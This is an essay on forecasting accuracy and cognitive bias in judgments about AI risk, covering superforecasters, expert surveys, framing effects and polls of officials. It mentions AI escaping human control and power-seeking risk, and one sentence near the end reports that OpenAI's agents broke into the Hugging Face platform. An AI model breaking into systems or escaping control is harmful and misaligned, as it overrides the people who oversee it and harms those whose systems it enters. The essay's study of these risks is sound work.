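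| Information (1 is perfect foresight) | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Noise (0 is none) | 1.02 | 0.28 | 0.06 |

A forecaster with no noise and a bias of 0.36 would give an average forecast of about 32% for changes that happen 20% of the time. With the superforecasters' bias of −0.09, the average would be about 18%, which is close to the true rate, and the estimate of this bias is compatible with zero. About half of the superforecasters' advantage came from less noise, a third from less bias and a sixth from more information.

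These shares are rough. The model does not fit the untrained forecasters closely, since it implies a score of about 0.25 and they scored 0.19. It gives a 90% probability that superforecasters were less biased than untrained individuals, but only a 73% probability that they were less biased than ordinary trained teams. According to the model, they were almost certainly less noisy than both.

Overconfidence also counts as noise in the model. Someone who says 95% and 5% when the evidence supports 80% and 20% is too extreme in both directions, but their forecasts are no higher or lower on average. By the definition used for officials and bridge players, that person has a bias. The model's result was that training worked almost entirely by reducing noise. But Chang and colleagues report that training reduced overconfidence, so it may have corrected a bias that is treated as noise in the model.

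In roughly the last ten days of a question, superforecasters' average forecasts fell below the rate at which changes occurred, and they became more biased than ordinary teams. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters were trying to win. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 5% chance but reports 0.5% will score very slightly better 19 times in 20 and much worse the other time. This lowers accuracy on average, but it may help someone who only wants to finish first. Scoring people on accuracy can therefore create a new bias if they also compete for rank.

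Combining forecasts removes much of the remaining noise. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging helps almost entirely by reducing noise, as one would expect if forecasters share their biases. This benefit is easy to mistake for individual skill. The widely repeated claim that superforecasters beat American intelligence analysts by 30% comes from a comparison that used the project's best method of combining forecasts, as *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* points out.

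### Within about a year

Most of the tournament's questions concerned events between a month and a year away. Kokotajlo reports that, within that range, the superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary forecasters were 100 days ahead.

Forecasters have no such record over longer periods. Kokotajlo quotes Tetlock's view that nobody has shown an ability to forecast politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the very obvious. In Tetlock's earlier study of experts, accuracy had fallen towards chance for forecasts five years ahead. The habits that helped in the tournament, such as starting from comparison classes, may still help with a question about 2050. But the project could not select people for accuracy on such questions, and a forecaster who is badly wrong about 2050 will not find out for decades.

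The record also provides little evidence about very small probabilities. A superforecaster told Kokotajlo that the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. Mellers and colleagues report in their 2019 chapter that rounding superforecasters' forecasts to the nearest 10% made them less accurate, so superforecasters could make fairly fine distinctions. But someone judging the chance of human extinction may have to tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, which is a different task, and such events are too rare for a track record to help much.

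## Checking AI researchers and forecasters of AI risk directly

Nobody can yet score a forecast of human extinction by 2100, but researchers can test coherence by asking equivalent questions in different words and checking whether the answers agree. They can also test correspondence by scoring forecasts about AI whose outcomes are now known, though one wrong forecast doesn't show a bias.

Some of the best-known estimates of AI risk come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and tried to persuade one another. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

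### Answers that depend on the question

The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 5%. In a follow-up survey of the same group, respondents first saw ten example probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming American president, and then gave their own estimates in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller than 5%. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

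This is incoherent, since almost nothing people learned between the surveys could justify such a change, but it doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth. The lower figure implies that extinction by 2100 is fifty times less likely than a given person being killed by lightning, and few of the people who gave that figure can have meant to imply this.

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, and either change could have lowered the estimates. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a risk of 5% as smaller than a risk of 1 in 20, so someone with a given level of worry would write a lower probability in the "1 in X" format. But it is hard to believe that this alone explains a factor of 750,000. The examples may have acted as anchors, since the median answer was close to the example about the president. The percentage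 format may also have anchored answers at 1%, because people like whole numbers and 1 is the smallest above zero. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to assign the two formats at random and, within each format, show some people common examples and others rare ones.

A member of the institute's staff, speaking personally on a discussion forum, thought the format had probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts had already formed views on the subject and superforecasters are more fluent in probability. Both reasons are sensible, but a smaller effect could still be large. If the odds format lowered the AI experts' median by a factor of only 1,000, their 3% would become about 1 in 33,000.

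In late 2025, another staff member wrote that the institute was building tests of framing into its panel of AI experts and would publish them later. Until it does, the claim that experts resist framing is a plausible guess. The physicians who chose between surgery and radiation also knew their subject, but the wording influenced them as much as it did patients.

When AI researchers predict how soon AI will reach human level, their answers depend partly on how the question is worded. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest wave, from 2024, but the 2023 wave has the most informative results on wording. In that wave, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers and randomly assigned them different versions of many questions (*Thousands of AI Authors on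 the Future of AI*).

Some researchers predicted when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others predicted when "full automation of labour" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

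If an occupation is a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. But the researchers predicted it would come 69 years later. The gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022, so it isn't peculiar to one sample.

Grace and colleagues don't know why researchers predicted a later date for full automation than for the question about tasks. Before answering about full automation, researchers predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest cases may have made full automation seem further off. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which would also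 bring that date forward. Someone could also reasonably think that a job involves more than its tasks. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that the answers depend on how the survey leads up to the question, and somewhat weaker evidence that the researchers contradicted themselves.

Another inconsistency is harder to excuse. One group of researchers said in how many years the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other gave the chance that it would arrive within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Both groups were estimating the same probability over time, so they should agree on when it reaches 50%, but the first group's answers implied 17 years and the second's 34. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) found similar effects in every prediction question in the 2016 survey.

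The 2047 date comes from pooling the two groups' answers. Pooling is a reasonable way to report a survey, but it doesn't remove bias, because nobody knows whether the truth lies between the two answers or outside them.

Wording made much less difference to the researchers' estimates of extinction. Grace and colleagues asked three similar questions about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answers were 5% or 10%, and the share of researchers who gave a probability of about 10% or more ranged from 41% to 51%. That share was 47% when the question covered any such catastrophe caused by advances in AI, and 51% when it covered only those caused by humans' inability to control AI. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because the second question covers only some of the same catastrophes, but a four-point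 difference between groups of this size could be due to chance. All three questions used percentages, so the results don't show how researchers would answer in the form "1 in X".

The surveys can still be useful for comparisons over time, which are fairly safe if the wording stays the same. In 2023, even the group that gave the later forecast expected high-level machine intelligence in 34 years, compared with 37 years in the combined forecast of 2022. The researchers had changed their minds by more than the choice of format could explain.

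### Scoring forecasts about AI

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the progress that occurred on four questions about AI. Three concerned benchmarks, or standard tests for AI systems: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading long texts). The fourth was about when an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

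| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results depended largely on how fast large language models improved, so they are weaker evidence against the superforecasters than four independent misses would be. Suppose a forecaster gives very rapid progress in language models a 10% chance, and expects all four results if it happens and none if it doesn't. She will give each result a 10% chance. Even if her view is exactly right, she will look badly wrong on all four questions one time in ten. If the questions were independent, this would happen to a well-calibrated forecaster only one time in 10,000.

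The same problem affects the comparison between the groups. Multiplying each group's four probabilities, as if the questions were independent, gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI. Treating the four results as one, and averaging each group's probabilities, gives about 2.5 to 1. The best figure is closer to the second, but probably somewhat higher, because the benchmarks weren't perfectly correlated.

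Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were further off than the superforecasters. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the total was only 0.01 million. On these questions, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate. The record therefore supports little more than the conclusion that superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks between 2022 and 2025, and it doesn't show that they underestimate technology in general.

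Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in neither group did better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Such rules work well for rare events that don't happen and quantities that change slowly, which many of the questions were about. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was no sign that the median did better than the trend rule.

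The organisers had hoped that accuracy on these questions would show whose views on extinction deserved more trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because 38 questions, many with unsurprising answers, may not separate good forecasters from lucky ones. But it does rule out a popular argument, made by both the worried and the unworried, that their own side had the better forecasting record.

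A similar surprise followed the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, was among the few tasks that respondents thought would probably take AI more than ten years. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. This result alone doesn't show a bias, because a forecast that AI will reach a 50% chance of success after 2033 still allows a real chance of success by 2026. This surprise also has much the same cause as the other four.

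Other forecasters have done better over shorter periods. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast was mostly right on the benchmarks related to AI research. The respondents resembled junior AI professionals who expected human-level AI soon, and three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. They were forecasting one year ahead rather than three, and some replied after OpenAI announced o3, one of the year's most important models, so the result doesn't show that they were better forecasters than the tournament's participants.

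### How the forecasts have changed

A forecaster who starts out wrong can still respond well to news. The institute now tracks such responses with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The experts include computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy institute staff.

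The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and repeated a question from the summer of 2025. Panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the people who answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed. The superforecasters' larger rise roughly halved their gap with the experts in nine months.

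On one benchmark, the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. In forecasts published in June 2026, the median expert expected that length to reach eight hours in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the public in 2037.

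The experts' answers to two related questions are hard to reconcile. METR's figure stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means doubling about every seven months. At that pace, it would pass eight hours around September 2027, well before 2030. The superforecasters' answers for 2026 imply almost the same month, so they too expected progress to slow, though by less. Predicting a slowdown is defensible, and a forecaster may doubt that METR can find enough long tasks to test. But the same gap would appear if people considered the recent trend only when forecasting a few months ahead.

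Before the survey closed, METR tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model and measured a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to what the experts had expected for the end of the year. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. "Often" is a lower standard than 80% of the time, so this doesn't settle the forecast, but 2030 already looks too late.

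Repeatedly revising a forecast in the same direction can reveal a bias. A forecaster who can predict that she will be more impressed by AI next year should be more impressed now, so a well-calibrated forecaster should be about as likely to be surprised in one direction as in the other. AI researchers' predicted date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, and the panel's ratings have since risen too. This looks like a habit of reacting too little to new evidence. However, it comes from one technology over a few years, and a single long run of unexpectedly fast progress would produce the same pattern among people with no such habit. Researchers had also moved their predictions later for 15 of the 18 specific tasks in both the 2016 and 2023 surveys, so the revisions were less uniform than the dates for high-level machine intelligence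 suggest.

Some of the panel's answers are easy to misread. The median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2100, and put its arrival at 2050 if it comes this century. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, not 50%. They also concern when most panellists would agree that such a system exists. An earlier question asked what percentage of panellists would choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI in 2030, and the institute at first reported the answers as probabilities. Someone certain that the panel would split evenly between two scenarios would answer 50% for each, so a 50% answer need not express any uncertainty. The institute changed its description after critics pointed this out.

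### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's progress on tests, but people can also overestimate how much it is helping them today. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR studied 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of nearly 40%.

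This study comes closer than any survey to showing a bias in how technical people judge AI, because it compares their beliefs with a measurement of their work. The result also fits what is known about feedback, since a programmer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it. But the sample was small, the margin of error for the extra time taken ran from about 2% to 39%, and the participants were users of AI tools rather than researchers who build them.

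The measured slowdown is out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial seemed to be about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR considered these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers refused to take part, or held back tasks, if they might have to work without AI. The 24% speedup that programmers originally expected may therefore have since come true for some of them. If so, the tools improved, but the programmers may still judge their own speed as poorly as before.

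### Selection, money or knowledge

Experts and superforecasters disagree so much about the risk of extinction that at least one group must be far from the truth, though bias is only one possible reason.

People who fear AI may be more likely to study its risks, and people who find it exciting may be more likely to build it. These attitudes may also affect who answers surveys about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Critics of the tournament, however, complained that its experts included too many effective altruists, whose movement increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also mentions the movement when criticising the AI Impacts survey.

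Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded to their survey at similar rates. This suggests that the sample isn't badly skewed by age or seniority, but nobody knows the opinions of those who didn't reply. Only about one in six replied in the 2022 wave, so a view held by most respondents could easily be a minority view in the field. For example, if 58% of respondents thought there was at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, as in 2023, but only 30% of nonrespondents agreed, the true share at that response rate would be about 35%.

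Selection into AI research can't fully explain the gap in the tournament, because experts on nuclear and biological risks, who had not chosen careers in AI, gave a median probability of 2% for extinction caused by AI. That is close to the AI experts' 3% and about five times the superforecasters' figure. But these experts had chosen to study catastrophes, and people who do that may be more willing than most to believe in a new one.

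Researchers' forecasts also vary with their backgrounds in ways that knowledge of AI doesn't obviously explain. In all three survey waves from 2016 to 2023, researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with one from North America, although both groups publish at the same conferences.

The effect of financial interest is harder to test, partly because it could bias forecasts in either direction. An employee of an AI company gains if investors expect great things, and may lose if the public expects disaster. A safety researcher's funding may depend on people taking the danger seriously. Researchers from the institute and several universities surveyed five groups, including AI companies' employees and academic economists, and the median respondent in each group expected annual economic growth of 2.5%. If money strongly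 shaped this forecast, the employees should have expected much more growth than the economists, so the result counts against a large effect, at least for the typical employee.

Some people have also acted against their financial interest. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reports that a researcher left Anthropic with a warning that the industry was not taking the stakes seriously enough. The resignation shows that this person's fear was sincere, but we can't infer from it what those who stayed believe. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 survey, 35% preferred slower progress and 39% preferred faster. The questions and samples differed, so the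 change may be smaller than it looks. In both surveys, the researchers were stating a preference about the pace of AI, which is not a bias.

Forecasters have interests too. The company Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, and the fifth wave of the expert panel asked when AI would beat superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the company objects that the institute's summary made superforecasters sound more impressed by AI than they were. Its stake in the answer is a reason to check the full results, but not to assume that the company is wrong.

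The remaining explanation is that one group knows something the other doesn't. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute looked for such a difference in a pilot study with eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast for a two-year period before 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. When both groups assumed that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%. Most of the disagreement apparently came from the superforecasters' doubt that AI would get that far.

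The superforecasters and experts agreed about AI progress but disagreed about its consequences. Both groups also estimated the chances of four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy use in a single year and an increase in disasters on the scale of COVID. The superforecasters' median estimates were all below 0.5%, and the experts' were all above 18%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed that AI progress had become three or ten times as fast, but a gap remained.

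So a difference in knowledge about AI can't easily explain the disagreement over disasters. The participants' written reasons suggest that the two groups imagined somewhat different worlds when answering the same question. The experts generally took threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes. With only 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude, these medians could easily change in a larger study.

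The next large set of the tournament's forecasts can be scored in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. If he does, the experts will have been closer on AI progress again, but the pilot suggests that the two groups could accept this and still disagree about whether that progress will end in disaster.

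## Writing a claim the evidence supports: officials deciding on AI risk

Governments have to decide what to do about AI while their expert advisers disagree about the chance of disaster. A critic of their decisions who says that officials misjudge catastrophic AI risk because of known biases would have to show that the officials' estimates are wrong in a particular direction and that a bias caused the error.

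### An argument about dangerous experiments

Johnson (2016), a law professor, makes a detailed argument of this form in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, though not about AI. He holds that American agencies can't be trusted to judge the dangers of their own research. One of his examples is a particle collider at Brookhaven, a government laboratory. Critics feared it might create "strange matter" that would destroy the Earth, and one safety calculation put the chance at no more than 1 in 10,000. Johnson points out that a 1 in 10,000 risk of killing everyone is equivalent to more than 700,000 certain deaths. But the figure was an upper limit, so the true risk could have been far smaller.

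He lists four tendencies that lead people to neglect such risks. Myopia makes an immediate loss, such as a cancelled programme, seem worse than a larger one years away. Probability neglect, as he uses the term, means worrying too much about certain losses and too little about uncertain ones. Optimism leads people to assume they will find a painless solution later. The availability heuristic leads them to underrate a disaster that has never happened.

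Johnson then argues that agencies are also subject to these tendencies. He cites research that found no clear difference in how much biases affect individuals and groups. He takes three reasons to expect bias in experts from the legal scholar David Dana: biases are wired into the brain, they are strongest on complex questions, and experts are especially overconfident. Politicians share these biases and may leave office before any harm appears, so he wants courts to review the most dangerous experiments.

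Applying findings about people in general to officials is reasonable for framing effects, which researchers have found in legislators and civil servants. It is less secure for Johnson's four tendencies. Dana observes that no studies show experts doing better on myopia and loss aversion, but that may only mean that few people have looked. Overconfidence also depends on the task, and the Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident.

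Johnson's confidence in courts is harder to defend. He thinks they can "get beyond mistake-inducing mental heuristics", but experiments show that irrelevant numbers influence judges too. His better reason is that courts have no stake in the experiment. This is part of his separate argument that an agency's staff gain from a successful project while the public bears most of the risk. That argument doesn't depend on cognitive bias. It could apply to a defence ministry assessing its own AI weapons, but it applies less well to an official regulating someone else's company.

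### What officials believe about AI

Few researchers have asked officials how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. The most direct evidence comes from *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between April and July 2026. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government.

The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Only about a quarter gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and most put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%.

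These figures are easy to overstate. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33%, so at least half of the respondents put the chance at 33% or lower.

The survey's best-known result is that 61% rated the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable, but this covers only the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions. Of these, 25 chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit, nine chose the same range for both, and 22 chose a lower range for the risk. The nine may have thought the risk was slightly below their limit, so the result clearly holds for only 25 people. It is also not a bias to think that society is running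 too much risk.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited people through professional networks, and they acknowledge that the sample probably includes too many who consider AI an important issue. Everyone saw the same wording and the same order of answers, so the survey can't show whether either influenced the estimates. Seventeen people gave inconsistent forecasts, such as a later date for a 10% chance of human-level AI than for a 50% chance, but they may only have misunderstood the format.

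Larger surveys of officials have covered other subjects. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) describes a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, 27% of whom said AI informs their views, but the questions it reports are about using AI. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators about AI policy and received 129 responses, all before ChatGPT was released. Surveys of AI risk experts are not a substitute for surveys of officials. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, of whom 12 worked in government.

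Public statements are easier to collect. In *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, Amram (2026) counted 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic AI risk seriously. The AI model Claude graded the statements, and Amram checked nearly all the senators' grades but fewer of the House members'. The count is evidence against the idea that Congress ignores the danger. But politicians may say what voters want to hear, and someone who takes the risk seriously could think its probability is 1% or 50%.

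Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing whether a known bias changes officials' estimates of catastrophic AI risk.

### From an average to one official

Even if such an experiment found a large bias, it would tell us little about any particular official. In the disease problem, 72% of students chose the certain programme when they read about lives saved and 22% when they read about deaths, but these figures only set limits on how many would have changed their answer if they had read the other version.

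Let c be the percentage who would choose the certain programme under both wordings. Then 72 − c would choose it only when reading about lives saved, and 22 − c only when reading about deaths. The total who would choose differently is

(72 − c) + (22 − c) = 94 − 2c

Since c can be anything from 0 to 22, between 50% and 94% of people would choose differently under the two wordings. The table also shows the limits for a smaller effect, in which 60% choose the certain option under one wording and 50% under the other.

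| | 72% and 22%: fewest switch | 72% and 22%: most switch | 60% and 50%: fewest switch | 60% and 50%: most switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain option both times | 22% | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| Gamble both times | 28% | 6% | 40% | 0% |
| Switch in the expected direction | 50% | 72% | 10% | 50% |
| Switch in the opposite direction | 0% | 22% | 0% | 40% |
| **All who switch** | **50%** | **94%** | **10%** | **90%** |

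Suppose that 60% of officials reject an AI safety rule after reading one memo, and 50% reject it after reading another that describes the same rule differently. The wording could change the choices of as few as one in ten officials, or as many as nine in ten if most of the changes cancel out. For an official who read the first memo and rejected the rule, the chance that the wording changed their decision is somewhere between one in six (10/60) and five in six (50/60), and the experiment can't narrow that range.

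An individual's error can also be in the opposite direction from the group's average error. In the national security survey, the middle half of the estimates of the chance of losing control of AI ran from 15% to 75%. If the right answer were 50%, the median of 33% would be too low, but the quarter of respondents who gave 75% or more would be too high. Urging them to worry more on the grounds that officials underestimate the risk would make their estimates worse.

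### Choosing the bias to suit the conclusion

People on both sides of the AI debate explain their opponents' beliefs psychologically. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses arguments speakers make about AI risk. Some say that complacency and denial are delaying work on safety, while others attribute fear of AI to fiction and culture, or to anxiety about losing status to a smarter machine.

Either side can cite the availability heuristic. Johnson argues that a strange-matter disaster is so much like a bad film that people can't take it seriously. The speakers who blame fiction argue nearly the opposite, that familiar stories have taught people to fear AI. When politicians show little interest in AI risk, one can say it is because no AI catastrophe comes to mind. In September 2026, people at Anthropic warned that AI could end humanity. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender,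 2026) described the reaction as panic, and one could also attribute that to availability.

The name of a bias may not show whether it makes people worry too much or too little about a risk. Johnson uses "probability neglect" to explain why people worry too little about unlikely disasters. *Heuristics and Biases in AI Decision-Making* (2024), a study of language models, defines the term as disregarding how likely something is because of vivid or emotional factors, which could make a frightening but improbable disaster seem more important than it is.

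Scope neglect, or insensitivity to the size of a number or period, can also make officials worry too little or too much. An official who feels much the same about 10 million deaths and 8 billion will worry too little about extinction. But one who ignores deadlines, as ordinary forecasters nearly did when predicting the fall of Assad's regime, may give a disaster within five years a probability that would make sense only for fifty.

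Whether a decision favours the status quo depends on what counts as the status quo. Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) that more than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back a ban on superintelligence, and the government said this was not the right approach. Either side could be accused of preferring the status quo, ministers for keeping existing policy and the lawmakers for wanting to keep the world as it was before superintelligence.

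Overconfidence can make an official too sure of safety or too sure of disaster. Too little confidence in the steps of an argument for catastrophe can also make the estimated risk too low. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divides the argument for catastrophe into premises and gives each a probability, while acknowledging that this method may introduce biases. If the right probability for each of six steps is 90%, the right probability for the conclusion is 53%. Someone who cautiously gives each step 80% will arrive at 26%.

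To avoid choosing a bias to fit the conclusion, a critic should say which way the bias would push the estimates before seeing them, and look for evidence that other explanations don't predict. The national security survey closed shortly before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. If the same people were more worried now, availability could be the reason, but the break-in was also real evidence about what AI can do. A rise in worry that faded within weeks, as the extra tests for blood clots did, would look more like availability, while a lasting rise would look more like learning.

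Another possible reason for officials' low concern is that some have never heard the argument that AI could be catastrophic. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts least familiar with safety concepts were the least worried about catastrophe, and officials may be similar. But people who are already worried may read more about safety, which could produce the same result.

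### A biased belief can be true

Even if a critic proves that an official's belief came from a bias, the belief may still be correct. Johnson describes how leading physicists, including Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, wrongly dismissed the possibility of splitting the uranium nucleus, and he suggests that wishful thinking often affected their field. But scientists on the atomic bomb project were right when they concluded that the first test would not set the atmosphere on fire. No one could have identified the wrong judgment just by knowing that physicists wanted their work to be safe.

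A bias does change how much weight the person's opinion deserves. Suppose 100 of 1,000 projects are dangerous. A careful official approves 855 of the 900 safe ones and mistakenly approves 20 of the dangerous ones, so about 2.3% of the approved projects (20 of 875) are dangerous. Another official wants every project to go ahead and approves all 1,000, of which 10% are dangerous. Someone who thought an approval came from the careful official, and then learns it came from the second, should raise the estimated chance of danger from 2.3% to 10%, which only returns it to what it would have been without any approval.

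The same reasoning applies to people who fear AI. If all of them were anxious about their status, their fear would be poor evidence of danger, but an AI system could still escape human control.

### Two versions of the claim

This version is too strong:

> Officials underestimate the risk of an AI catastrophe because of availability bias and overconfidence.

The evidence supports this one:

> Legislators and civil servants have shown framing effects and other biases in experiments, so how a briefing describes AI risk may influence officials' judgments. Nobody has measured how large that influence is, or whether it makes officials worry too little or too much.

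To justify a claim closer to the stronger one, researchers could run a paired experiment on officials who work on AI and members of the public with similar education. Participants would estimate the chances of specific kinds of harm from AI within two years, so that researchers could later score the answers. Some participants, chosen at random, would first read a vivid account of a past AI incident, while others would read the same facts in a table. A second random split would compare percentages with the "1 in X" format. Participants would also decide whether to delay a hypothetical AI system, which would show whether any change in their estimates affected their choices. The researchers would publish their predictions in advance, including the direction of each effect.

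Recruiting enough officials would be the main difficulty. The researchers would need about 390 officials for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point shift in a yes-or-no decision. A sample of 111 split in two could reveal a framing effect as large as the one found in legislators, but not a modest one. Mauro quotes a member of the Forecasting Research Institute as saying that national security officials had been very difficult to reach.

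Some months later, half of the participants would answer the other version of the questions, and the rest would answer the same version again. Comparing the two halves would show how many people change their answers because of the wording and how many are just inconsistent. If officials' forecasts turned out too low, and the version designed to counter availability brought them closer to what happened, the researchers could say that availability was one reason these officials underestimated harm from AI over two years, but not that it led them to underestimate the risk of extinction.
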